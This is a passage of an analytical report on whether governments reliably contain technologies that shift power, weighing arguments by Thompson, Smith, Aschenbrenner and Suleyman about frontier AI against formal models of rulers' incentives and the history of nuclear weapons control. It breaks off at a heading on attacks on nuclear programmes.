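# Do States Reliably Contain Technologies That Shift Power? The Historical Record and Frontier AI

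## The claim that states always contain technologies that shift power

Governments have kept some new technologies secret, bought others on the market, paid to spread a few and left many alone. Several writers on artificial intelligence nonetheless see a rule, here called the containment claim, that states move to control a technology when it threatens to change who holds power. Power means the ability to coerce, tax, inform or outproduce others, within a country or between countries. These writers infer that frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them) will also come under state control. People deciding whether to plan for AI companies to stay independent or to count on the state to step in need to know whether the claim is true.

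### Thompson's argument

Technology business analyst Ben Thompson made the bluntest recent version of the claim in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery in March 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had just moved to blacklist the AI company Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models.

Thompson begins with international law, which he calls fake. Treaties exist, but no body above states is strong enough to enforce them, so what matters in the end is which states can coerce others. In an interview on the talk show TBPN shortly afterwards, he applied the same argument to domestic law, saying that he ultimately pays his taxes because someone with a gun will come to his house if he doesn't.

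Thompson next argues that some capabilities limit what even a strong state can do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If AI is that powerful, a private company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson concludes that no government will tolerate this, so either the company accepts a subordinate role and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes the man who runs it.

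Thompson says that current models are obviously not yet powerful enough to rival the military, so his argument depends on their developing as Amodei predicts. It also depends on a company refusing the military's terms. If a company built the same models and sold them on those terms, the government would have no reason to act under Thompson's argument, and his first outcome could come about through an ordinary sale, without any state restriction.

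He meant all this as a prediction. On TBPN he said that the article was not normative, that by "intolerable" he meant intolerable "to those with power", and that he wished he had said so in the text. The essay was easy to misread because it also says he would rather see the US government hold such power than Amodei, whose judgment on security he does not trust. The journalist Nilay Patel, quoted in Gruber (2026), read the piece as a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Both readings concern whether state control would be right, but history can only help predict whether it will happen.

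Thompson also gave the interviewers reasons to think that AI would be harder to control than the bomb. Inspectors can track fissile material and spot an enrichment plant, while a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are software. AI also costs so much to develop that a company has to sell to everyone to pay for it, so the government starts as one customer among many. He recalled that in the early days of the chipmaker Intel, Robert Noyce decided the company would sell chips to the government but not design chips for it, mainly because the volumes were too small. These points bear on whether the state would succeed in controlling AI, but they don't weaken its motive to try.

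### Smith, Karp and Aschenbrenner

The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed Thompson's conclusion but based it on a more familiar idea, the state's monopoly on force. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* he notes that an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb, because the owner of one nuclear bomb could destroy a city before the army could stop him. People in the AI industry expect their product to become at least that powerful. If they are right, a company that demands full control over frontier AI is in effect asking for private nuclear weapons, and Smith thinks it unreasonable to expect any state to agree. He thinks the company's only options are to submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

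The second half of his essay seems to conflict with this claim. Smith writes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may soon be more dangerous than any gun, yet nobody regulates them as weapons. He thinks this is because nobody has yet used one for a massacre, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. He also mentions that the public may own cars, which can kill a crowd, because controlling them like guns would wreck the economy. On his account, a state may react only after a disaster, and some dangerous machines are too useful for it to restrict much.

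Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, predicted nationalisation from a different cause. He warned a technology conference that month that left and right would agree on taking over AI companies if those companies took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). Voter anger would drive this kind of nationalisation, even if AI did not affect the military balance. Gioino explains that Karp also had a commercial interest in the dispute, because Palantir's products depend on models such as Anthropic's.

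Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the most detailed forecast two years earlier. His chapter *IV. The Project*, in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). In his scenario, accumulating results convince scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration follows, perhaps an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon, and the government then takes control, late and clumsily. Like Thompson, he calls his main claim descriptive, though much of the chapter argues for the project. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

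Part of the idea soon reached Washington when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). When Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the rest had not happened. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. Dubach called the political verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's dates were still ahead.

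Karp aside, these writers lean heavily on the atomic bomb as a precedent. It fits their claim poorly, because the US government built the bomb itself and never had to take it from a private owner. Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, tries to fill this gap with a thought experiment in which a private firm tests a bomb in 1945 and offers President Truman two of them, fitted with a switch that disarms them near cities. Torenberg, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, concedes that the real bomb came out of a government programme but calls that circumstantial. It may be circumstantial to his moral question of who ought to hold such a weapon, but it matters a good deal to a claim about what states reliably do, since a state can more easily keep a technology it has made than take one that somebody else has made, owns and sells.

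### Suleyman's opposite rule

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), and again in *Containment for AI* (2024), he argues that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and spreads widely. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the eight years after he built his first, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons only "a very partial and uneasy exception". Armies have used them in only one war, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak, but thousands of warheads remain, new states keep trying to build them, and the record of accidents is alarming.

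His book also lists attempts to restrict technology. According to the summary in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, the targets included the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving), and Tokugawa Japan and China under the Qianlong emperor resisted foreign technology in general. Suleyman says none of these attempts worked in the long run. A reviewer in the Raspberry Pi Official Magazine called his examples cherry-picked, which is a fair worry when a handful of cases is used to support a law of history. Mitcham and Fuchs observe that Suleyman spends three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, yet reminds readers throughout that it must be.

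Suleyman and Thompson disagree less than they seem to, because Suleyman writes about outcomes over decades and centuries, while Thompson writes about what a government does when it feels threatened. Both would be right if rulers always tried to contain such technologies and always failed. Suleyman's list of failures slightly supports Thompson's claim, since each is a case where someone tried to contain a technology.

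### Four claims that travel as one

"States always contain technologies that shift power" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

- **States will want control.** The arguments from force support this best. It is also the hardest to observe, because officials may want control, decide that the price is too high and leave no trace of the wish. Formal models of rulers' incentives bear mostly on this point.
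- **States will attempt it.** Smith commits himself to this much when he writes that any nation-state will "try to seize control of frontier AI in some way".
- **States will achieve it at home.** Thompson and Aschenbrenner both go this far. A government can certainly beat a company on its own soil. But beating a company is different from controlling a technology: if Anthropic vanished, its competitors would remain, and so would every open-weight model, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download and run. Thompson himself says that the incentives to build more models are massive, and he favours open release.
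- **States will achieve it against rivals.** Thompson's first premise tells against this one. If nobody can enforce law between states, nobody can enforce a ban between them either, except by being stronger and taking the risk. He sees the danger in the case of China. Should export controls cut China off from advanced chips, and should AI matter as much as Amodei says, then China's best move might be to destroy TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker on which American AI depends, so that nobody has the technology. Aschenbrenner does call for a nonproliferation regime, with America enforcing it if necessary, but he presents it as something the United States will need. He offers little reason to think it would hold.

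The step from wanting to achieving is where most of the argument's weight rests, and the writers above spend very little time on it.

### What counts as containment

In an extract from his book, *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman defines containment broadly, as the ability to control, limit or close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. His article adds better technical safety, company ownership models and pressure from citizens. By that definition, a company that tests its own product carefully is already containing it. To test a claim about states, this report uses a narrower definition, in which containment is state action that limits who may build, own, transfer or use a technology. Domestic control is containment aimed at a state's own citizens and companies, including by state ownership. Denial to rivals is containment aimed at other states, through secrecy, export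 bans, treaties or force.

Instead of containing a technology, a state can adopt it for its own use, subsidise it, buy it, or ignore it. Adoption is the main challenge to the containment claim, because a government that sees a technology shifting power may want more of it, sooner. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes this case using electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Armed forces depend on all of them, but the government remains only a customer, often not the largest. The paper's explanation is that large-scale nationalisation costs a lot and adds little, since a state can keep its secrets and its technological lead without it.

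These responses can overlap. Aschenbrenner's own example is Boeing, which may sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners to whoever wants them. The restriction on fighter sales is containment, while the government's orders for fighters are purchases, however large.

### Two ways to make the claim empty

If any state response counts as containment, no counterexample can refute the containment claim. Aschenbrenner's forecast comes close to being this broad. Situational Awareness allows for outright nationalisation, but also for a joint venture, a more or less voluntary merger, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so a few large contracts could fulfil the forecast. Similarly, if Congress funded the commission's Manhattan Project, that would be a subsidy, and it would be containment only if the law also stopped others from building the same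 systems. Even the narrow definition includes some trivial cases, such as driving licences, which limit who may use a car. A limit should count only if it binds the people or states whose gain in power was at stake and the government imposed it for that reason. A postscript to Smith's essay notes that governments restricted hobby drones almost from the start, but probably because of nuisance and privacy, not because they foresaw that drones would become weapons.

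The claim also becomes true by definition if only the technologies that states restricted count as power-shifting. Suppose that a government leaves AI companies alone for ten years. A defender of the claim can reply that AI was not so powerful after all, or is not powerful yet. Thompson's wording leaves that reply open because it makes everything depend on the extent to which AI matches nuclear weapons. To avoid this circularity, the shift in power has to be judged on separate evidence: who could coerce, tax, inform or outproduce whom before and after the technology spread, and what rulers and their rivals expected at the time. By that standard electricity and steel belong in the sample, although there is no well-known struggle to contain them. Aschenbrenner does better than the others on this point because he gave dates, so his prediction fails if they pass without the response he predicted.

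### The questions for each case

Four questions keep the different claims apart when one looks at a particular technology.

1. Did the state try to contain it? Buying it, funding it or using it is not enough.
2. Did the state control its own population, so that the people and companies it meant to stop did in fact go without?
3. Did it deny the technology to rival states?
4. How long did the result last?

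How long containment lasts matters because Suleyman's "long run" doesn't distinguish a brief delay from a long one. *The Coming Wave* would count a ruler who keeps a technology out for a century as having failed, even if he did very well by his own standard. For AI, even a short delay may be useful. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war, so a government that shared his view might settle for a delay that short.

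## Why a state would contain a technology, and why it might not

Thompson and Smith both base their predictions on the state's need to hold more force than any company. Social scientists have studied related questions for about a century. They conclude that a ruler should try to contain a threatening technology under some conditions and adopt it as fast as he can under others.

### The monopoly of force

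In 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Smith's point about private tanks and bombs follows almost directly, because a government that private owners could overpower would no longer meet this definition.

Weber held that other people may use force as far as the state permits it, so his definition allows for hunters with rifles, private guards and privately owned arms makers. The state must decide who may use force, but it doesn't need to own the weapons. The definition also covers only coercion, so it gives a state no particular reason to restrict a technology that makes merchants richer or news travel faster, although either can change who holds power. Because it is a definition, no case can refute it. A government that loses its monopoly has stopped being a state in Weber's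 sense. To predict what governments will do, one also has to know what they would have to spend or give up to contain a technology.

### The political replacement effect

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, ask why some nineteenth-century governments resisted railways and factories, even though a richer country gives its ruler more to tax. They find it incomplete to say, as the usual answer did, that interest groups blocked whatever would cost them money, because a group that can block a technology and is sure of staying powerful could instead allow it and take a share of the gains. British landowners, for example, supported industrialisation even though it hurt land values. But a ruler who loses office can no longer make anyone pay him, so no promise of compensation will win his consent beforehand. He therefore has an incentive to block an innovation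 that makes losing office more likely, which is called the political replacement effect.

**Toy example 1: a ruler and an innovation.** A ruler values staying in office at 100. An innovation would bring him 10 in extra revenue but raise his risk of losing office by 0.2. His expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which exceeds the gain of 10, so he blocks it. Now suppose a neighbouring state is arming, and blocking the innovation would add a 0.15 risk of a defeat that would also remove him from office. Adopting it now brings him 10 in revenue and avoids an expected loss of 15. The total benefit of 25 exceeds the expected loss of 20, so he adopts it, even though it threatens his rule as much as before. Any added risk of defeat above 0.10 would lead him to adopt.

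In the full model, citizens decide whether the ruler stays. Each period he chooses whether to adopt an innovation that costs nothing and multiplies output by α > 1. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him, and either keep him or bring in a newcomer, who always adopts the innovation. Whoever is then in office collects taxes, and a ruler who has been replaced gets nothing from then on.

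His chance of keeping office is

- ½ + µ if he adopts, and
- ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks,

with each figure held between 0 and 1. Here µ is the advantage he has from already being in power, which is small when political competition is strong. The number γ is at least 1, and it measures how much more secure he is when nothing changes. The term α − 1 comes off because the citizens know that a newcomer would adopt, so blocking gives them a reason to throw him out. The ruler blocks when the better odds outweigh the lost revenue:

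½ + γµ − (α − 1) > α(½ + µ)

As long as both chances lie strictly between 0 and 1, this is the same as γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2µ).

The table uses invented numbers, with an innovation that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and γ = 2.

| Ruler's position | Chance of survival if he adopts | The same, times 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition (µ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
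| Partly secure (µ = 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | blocks |
| Fully secure (µ = 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

Blocking therefore suits rulers who are only partly secure. Under strong competition, citizens are likely to remove a ruler who holds the economy back, and a fully secure ruler has nothing to fear from change. A serious foreign threat reduces the number of rulers who block. In an extended version of the model, a more productive country is harder to invade, so α counts twice when invasion is a real possibility whether or not the ruler adopts. The partly secure ruler then compares 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.70, or about 0.85, with 0.80, and adopts.

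In this model, bigger gains also make a ruler less likely to block an innovation. If the innovation raised output by 30% instead of 10%, the partly secure ruler would adopt it, by 0.91 to 0.60. This is a problem for the containment claim, which is about technologies with very large effects. A technology with larger effects plausibly also does more to unsettle a ruler, so γ should rise along with α. But the outcome then depends on which rises faster, and the model doesn't specify either number.

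Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons why innovation might threaten a ruler. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched the bourgeoisie. It may also change where unrest is likely. A ruler with a small army keeps his troops in the regions he knows are restless, but after an economic upheaval he no longer knows where to send them. Finally, a ruler who won power because he suited the old conditions may be no better suited than anyone else to the new ones. Only the first reason requires the technology to give power to a particular group, as Thompson fears AI will give it to AI companies.

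In the model, a ruler with a large income from the old order, such as feudal land rents, is more likely to block innovation because he would lose more with his office. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it makes the new industries more profitable. Every new ruler adopts one innovation on taking power, so technology advances slowly even in a country whose rulers usually block it. Eventually the taxes from new industry can outweigh the old rents, and after that no ruler blocks innovation, though for some parameter values this never happens.

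### How well the model fits the nineteenth century

Austria fits this account best, since Emperor Francis refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first steam line opened only after his death in 1835. In Russia, according to the historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite, officials feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson overstate the contrast with his predecessor, Nicholas I, by counting only one railway line under Nicholas. A short line out of St Petersburg opened in 1837, and a much longer one to Moscow, which Nicholas himself ordered, opened in 1851.

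Britain and Germany are their examples of secure elites. The House of Lords protected British landowners into the twentieth century. Many of Prussia's landed nobles, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east until around 1850, when they began to ally with industrialists. That alliance kept them in power.

Japan fits the model less well. The Tokugawa government banned almost all overseas trade. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders decided to industrialise, and they left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. A constitution modelled on Prussia's kept the oligarchy in control. In the model, a government can only block industry or let industry weaken it. Japan's leaders had a third option because they could influence who would own the industry, and a government worried about AI companies may well prefer that option.

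Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of history "necessarily speculative" and ask for statistical tests. The weak point is µ, because nobody measured how secure these elites were separately from what they did, and it is easy to decide afterwards that an elite which allowed factories must have felt safe. They also define technology broadly enough to include property law and courts, so a tsar who merely kept serfdom counts as blocking it. In the model, a ruler who decides to block a technology always succeeds, at no expense. The model is therefore a theory of what rulers want, which is only the first of the four versions of the containment claim.

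### Promises between states

A ruler can't rely on a pension promised by the people who will replace him, and states have much the same trouble trusting each other's promises. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) treats Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model of coups and democratic transitions as one instance of a mechanism that also causes wars.

Fearon begins *Rationalist explanations for war* with the puzzle of why wars happen even though they are costly. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 40 to each state. If one gives the other 40 without a fight, it keeps 60. Powell shows that such a bargain always exists when fighting is costly, and that two states that know each other's strength should find it.

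The bargain breaks down when power is about to shift. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, the rising and declining states would both prefer to avoid fighting through a guarantee that the rising state won't exploit its strength later, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant. This commitment problem can lead to preventive action, meaning force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The rising state could offer compensation in advance, but it can't hand over more than there is to divide today. Compensation may still be enough if the shift is small or slow.

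Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that confer power on whoever holds them, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A powerful technology resembles the Golan Heights because a state that lets its rival have it will face a stronger rival in every later negotiation. Powell also argues that, even without a sudden shift in power, a state may choose war if deterring a rival year after year would take more resources than fighting once to remove the threat.

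The theory is less clear about what force achieves. If a strike only delays the rival's programme, the rival can start again, and neither side has more reason than before to trust the other's promises.

### Shifts that a rival can see coming

Much of the earlier work attributed shifts in power to uneven economic growth, which no government can simply stop. Monteiro points out in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that growth rarely produces shifts that are both large and rapid. Most such shifts follow from a decision to invest in military strength.

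Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model that decision. If the adversary can see the investment perfectly, it will attack before the investment shifts power. The would-be investor knows this and doesn't start, so there is peace. If the investor can hide the work, it may try to finish before the adversary finds out. Knowing this, the adversary may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. The danger of war therefore depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing, as well as on the size of the shift. The model applies most obviously to nuclear programmes.

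**Toy example 2.** A rival's programme would shift 30 points from a state to the rival. A strike would certainly end the programme, but the state would lose 20 points by striking. If the state is sure the programme exists, it strikes, because losing 20 points is better than losing 30. If it is only 50% sure, its expected loss from not striking is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, which is less than 20, so it does not strike. It strikes only if it is more than two-thirds sure, because only then is the expected loss from not striking greater than 20 points.

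The other numbers matter as much as the state's confidence. A shift of 15 points would not justify the strike even if the state were certain. Nor would a strike that only halved the loss, since it would save the state 15 but lose it 20. If sabotage would lose the state only 10, which is roughly the hope behind proposals to sabotage rival AI projects, the state would need to be only a little over one-third sure. The example takes the state's belief as given, but in Debs and Monteiro's model the rival is also choosing, and the state's estimate has to account for the rival's temptation to build in secret.

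Better information doesn't always favour peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that it could not satisfy Hitler. His argument is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's because the two concern different kinds of information. Seeing a rival's weapons programme helps preserve peace when the rival can still drop it, whereas learning what the rival wants may only show that no acceptable bargain exists.

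The deterrence result makes the historical record harder to interpret. If threats work, a rival never starts its programme and nobody strikes anything, so a list of strikes will leave out the most successful cases of denial. But a state that never built a weapon should count as deterred only if there is some sign that its leaders wanted one and held back because they expected an attack. The model is a poor fit for general-purpose technologies, those used across most of an economy. No single decision gives a country electricity, so a rival has no obvious moment to make a threat.

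### Competition as a reason to adopt

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states copy the military methods of the most successful power, because those that don't are likely to fall behind and become vulnerable. On this view, a state that goes without a technology that shifts power puts itself at risk. Joseph Stalin reasoned similarly in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under.

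Competition can have a similar effect even if leaders never think in these terms. Bertram argues in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that a higher level of technology raises a state's chance of surviving economic and military conflict. Over enough time, the surviving states will tend to be those that adopted useful technology, whatever their reasons.

This is a mild form of technological determinism, a label that critics mostly use to dismiss an argument. Each ruler remains free to refuse a technology, and the argument concerns only the harm that refusal is likely to bring. An isolated state might suffer none for decades. The harm also depends on whether the technology helps in the competition that the state actually faces, and it may come after the ruler who refused is dead. A frightened government can copy its neighbour within a few years, while selection may take generations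 and is a weak guide to what any one government will do next.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, test the link between competition among states and the adoption of technology, using twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about 200 years and in nearly 160 countries. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states than when a few held most of it. They argue that competition makes it riskier to fall behind, so leaders become more willing to overrule the people at home who would lose from change. Their work builds on political scientist Mark Taylor's idea of "creative insecurity", which holds that governments back new technology when they fear foreign threats more than domestic ones. Acemoglu and Robinson reach much the same conclusion by considering the ruler's incentives.

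The evidence is broad but doesn't quite settle the matter. Milner and Solstad try to explain worldwide waves of adoption, and explicitly not why one country adopted faster than another. They also chose technologies that became important. A technology that states had suppressed everywhere could hardly have made the list, so the sample was likely to favour adoption.

They warn in their survey of earlier research that governments often restrict a technology because existing industries ask them to. One study they cite attributes to lobbying half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. A ban that protects canal owners from railways looks the same as one that protects a king from revolution, but only the second is containment in the sense used here. Counting cases of containment therefore requires finding out who wanted each restriction and why.

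### What the cases should show

The theories make different predictions, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Theory | When a state should contain a technology | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of force | Private owners could use it to coerce others | A state knowingly leaves private owners free to use something that could overpower its own forces |
| Political replacement effect | The ruler is only partly secure, earns a lot from the old order and has no serious foreign enemy | A ruler in that position welcomes an innovation that strengthens his opponents, or a fully secure ruler blocks one |
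| Commitment problem, including Debs and Monteiro's model | A rival's programme would shift power far and fast, and the state can detect it and stop it at a bearable cost | A state sees such a programme, could stop it cheaply and for good, and lets it finish |
| Copying and competitive selection | Rarely at home when competition is strong, and more often when rivals are few or weak | States in close competition give up a useful technology for generations and lose no ground |

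Each of these theories gives a reason that applies to some states and some technologies, and none implies that states always contain technologies that shift power. The reasons can also conflict, most clearly when a state faces foreign danger. A threatening rival gives a ruler more reason to allow a technology at home, because he needs the strength, and more reason to keep it from the rival. If the theories are right, states under foreign pressure should often restrict the technology less at home but control its export more strictly, and states without serious enemies should often do the reverse.

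A ruler who needs a technology may also fear the people who own it. The Japanese solution, in which the government promotes the technology and maintains close ties with its owners, would serve him better than a ban or free adoption. This can look like ordinary industrial policy, and it counts as containment only if the government also prevents everyone outside the favoured group from building or owning the technology.

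## Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the main precedent for the containment claim. Within a year of bombing Hiroshima, the United States had put nearly every part of the technology under state ownership or licence, and eighty years later only nine states have the weapon. But many of the countries without the bomb could have made it and chose not to, so the small number of nuclear states is weaker evidence for containment than it first appears.

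### State ownership in the United States

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in July of that year, and President Truman signed it on 1 August. Lawmakers imposed the Act's controls even though they conceded in its opening section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect "social, economic, and political structures".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up an Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who already owned such material lost title to it and received compensation. Only the Commission could own plants that produced the material, except research plants too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the government's plants under contract, subject to inspection. Miners could extract uranium ore but needed a licence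 to transfer it. No private person could make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's permission, and the Commission could make weapons only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year.

Congress also restricted information. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, until the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. No official had to classify the information first, so a physicist's new idea about bomb design was restricted as soon as he had it. Such information was later called "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death.

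Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. Congress revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation, and required anyone who made a relevant discovery to report it to the Commission. An invention that also had ordinary uses could keep its patent, but the owner had no rights over its use in weapons or in producing fissionable material.

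All this is containment in the narrow sense, because the restrictions bound people who might otherwise have owned the technology, and Congress imposed them for national defence. But the government already owned most of what the Commission received, including the weapons, the plants and the property of the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that had built the bomb. The compensation clauses suggest that Congress expected some private claims, for instance from patent holders or researchers, but the Act is mainly an example of a state keeping a weapon it had made.

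### What Congress gave back in 1954

The 1946 rules left almost no room for private nuclear power stations, because uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium and the Commission could not license plutonium production outside research. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed the Commission to license companies to own and operate nuclear plants. It also made civilian nuclear inventions patentable again and let the Commission supply nuclear material to countries that had signed a cooperation agreement.

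Until 1964, Congress did not allow private ownership of nuclear fuel. The U.S. government kept title to it, and licensed companies paid to use it under an arrangement similar to a loan. The terms could not allow anyone to build a weapon with the fuel.

The ban on privately owned nuclear plants lasted eight years, and the ban on privately owned nuclear fuel lasted eighteen. The ban on private nuclear weapons is still in force, and no private owner anywhere has built one. Congress wanted a civilian industry and could allow one without giving up government control of weapons, because the two could be separated to a useful degree.

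The U.S. government had more trouble controlling information about nuclear weapons than controlling nuclear material. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet test

In early 1946, while Congress was still debating the domestic law, a State Department committee proposed giving much of the technology to the United Nations. Under its plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a UN authority would own every uranium mine and every plant that made fissionable material. It would also supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them. According to a history excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, no government seriously proposed such intrusive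 control of any other armament in the 1940s. The proposal got as far as it did partly because many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and because the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for it.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk at the start, a pure case of the commitment problem. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

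A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Andrei Gromyko, who argued the Soviet side at the time, wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, quotes him in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk and adds that Truman didn't see the bomb mainly as a shared danger either.

That left secrecy as the way to keep the bomb from other states. A 1949 American intelligence report put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its spies had penetrated the American project during the war, and it had many capable physicists and engineers. Hiroshima had also already shown that a bomb would work, which was the most valuable secret.

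The 1946 Act also cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed technology and people to the wartime project. The encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the rift with Britain that followed. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Secrecy may well have delayed both rivals and allies somewhat, but the American monopoly lasted only four years.

### A treaty, and the pressure behind it

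For much of the next two decades, the United States spread nuclear technology while trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under its Atoms for Peace programme, it shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries to gain influence. Other suppliers did much the same. India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974 with the help of a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* cites research showing that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they later faced an international crisis.

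By the mid-1960s the two superpowers were worried enough to cooperate. They negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is a bargain between two groups of states:

- States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear work.
- States that had already tested a weapon promised not to pass the technology on, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

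All parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology. The treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which had weapons programmes. Inspectors checked only the materials and sites that a government chose to declare. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider rights of access but binds only the states that accept it, about 140 by Robichaud's count. A state can also stay within the rules while it builds enrichment plants that bring it close to a weapon.

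India's 1974 test led the main exporters to agree on a "trigger list" of items that no supplier should sell unless the buyer accepted inspections, and to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Suppliers had to act together because a buyer refused by one could otherwise go to another with looser rules. Robichaud thinks these controls held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Rosenthal and Stern, in a textbook chapter that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints in part, judge that illicit trade has undermined the controls.

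The superpowers also discouraged their allies from seeking a bomb. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without one, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. American protection offered West Germany and Japan much of the security of having a bomb without paying for one or alarming their neighbours. States that sought a bomb also faced the threat of sanctions, which the UN later imposed on Iraq, Iran and North Korea with mixed results.

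### Forecasts and the present count

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He based this on a secret study in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had done so by then, India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never did. After India's 1974 test, the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since.

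Robichaud counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2023: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

The old forecasts were partly right, even though they were far above that number. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed some ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is the hardest step towards a bomb. If Kennedy's "capability" means the ability to build a weapon, his range was about right or even low. Forecasters mostly failed to foresee that governments able to build a bomb would decide against it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, had written in 1960 that no country with the physical means to build one had yet resisted the temptation.

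### Attacks on nuclear programmes

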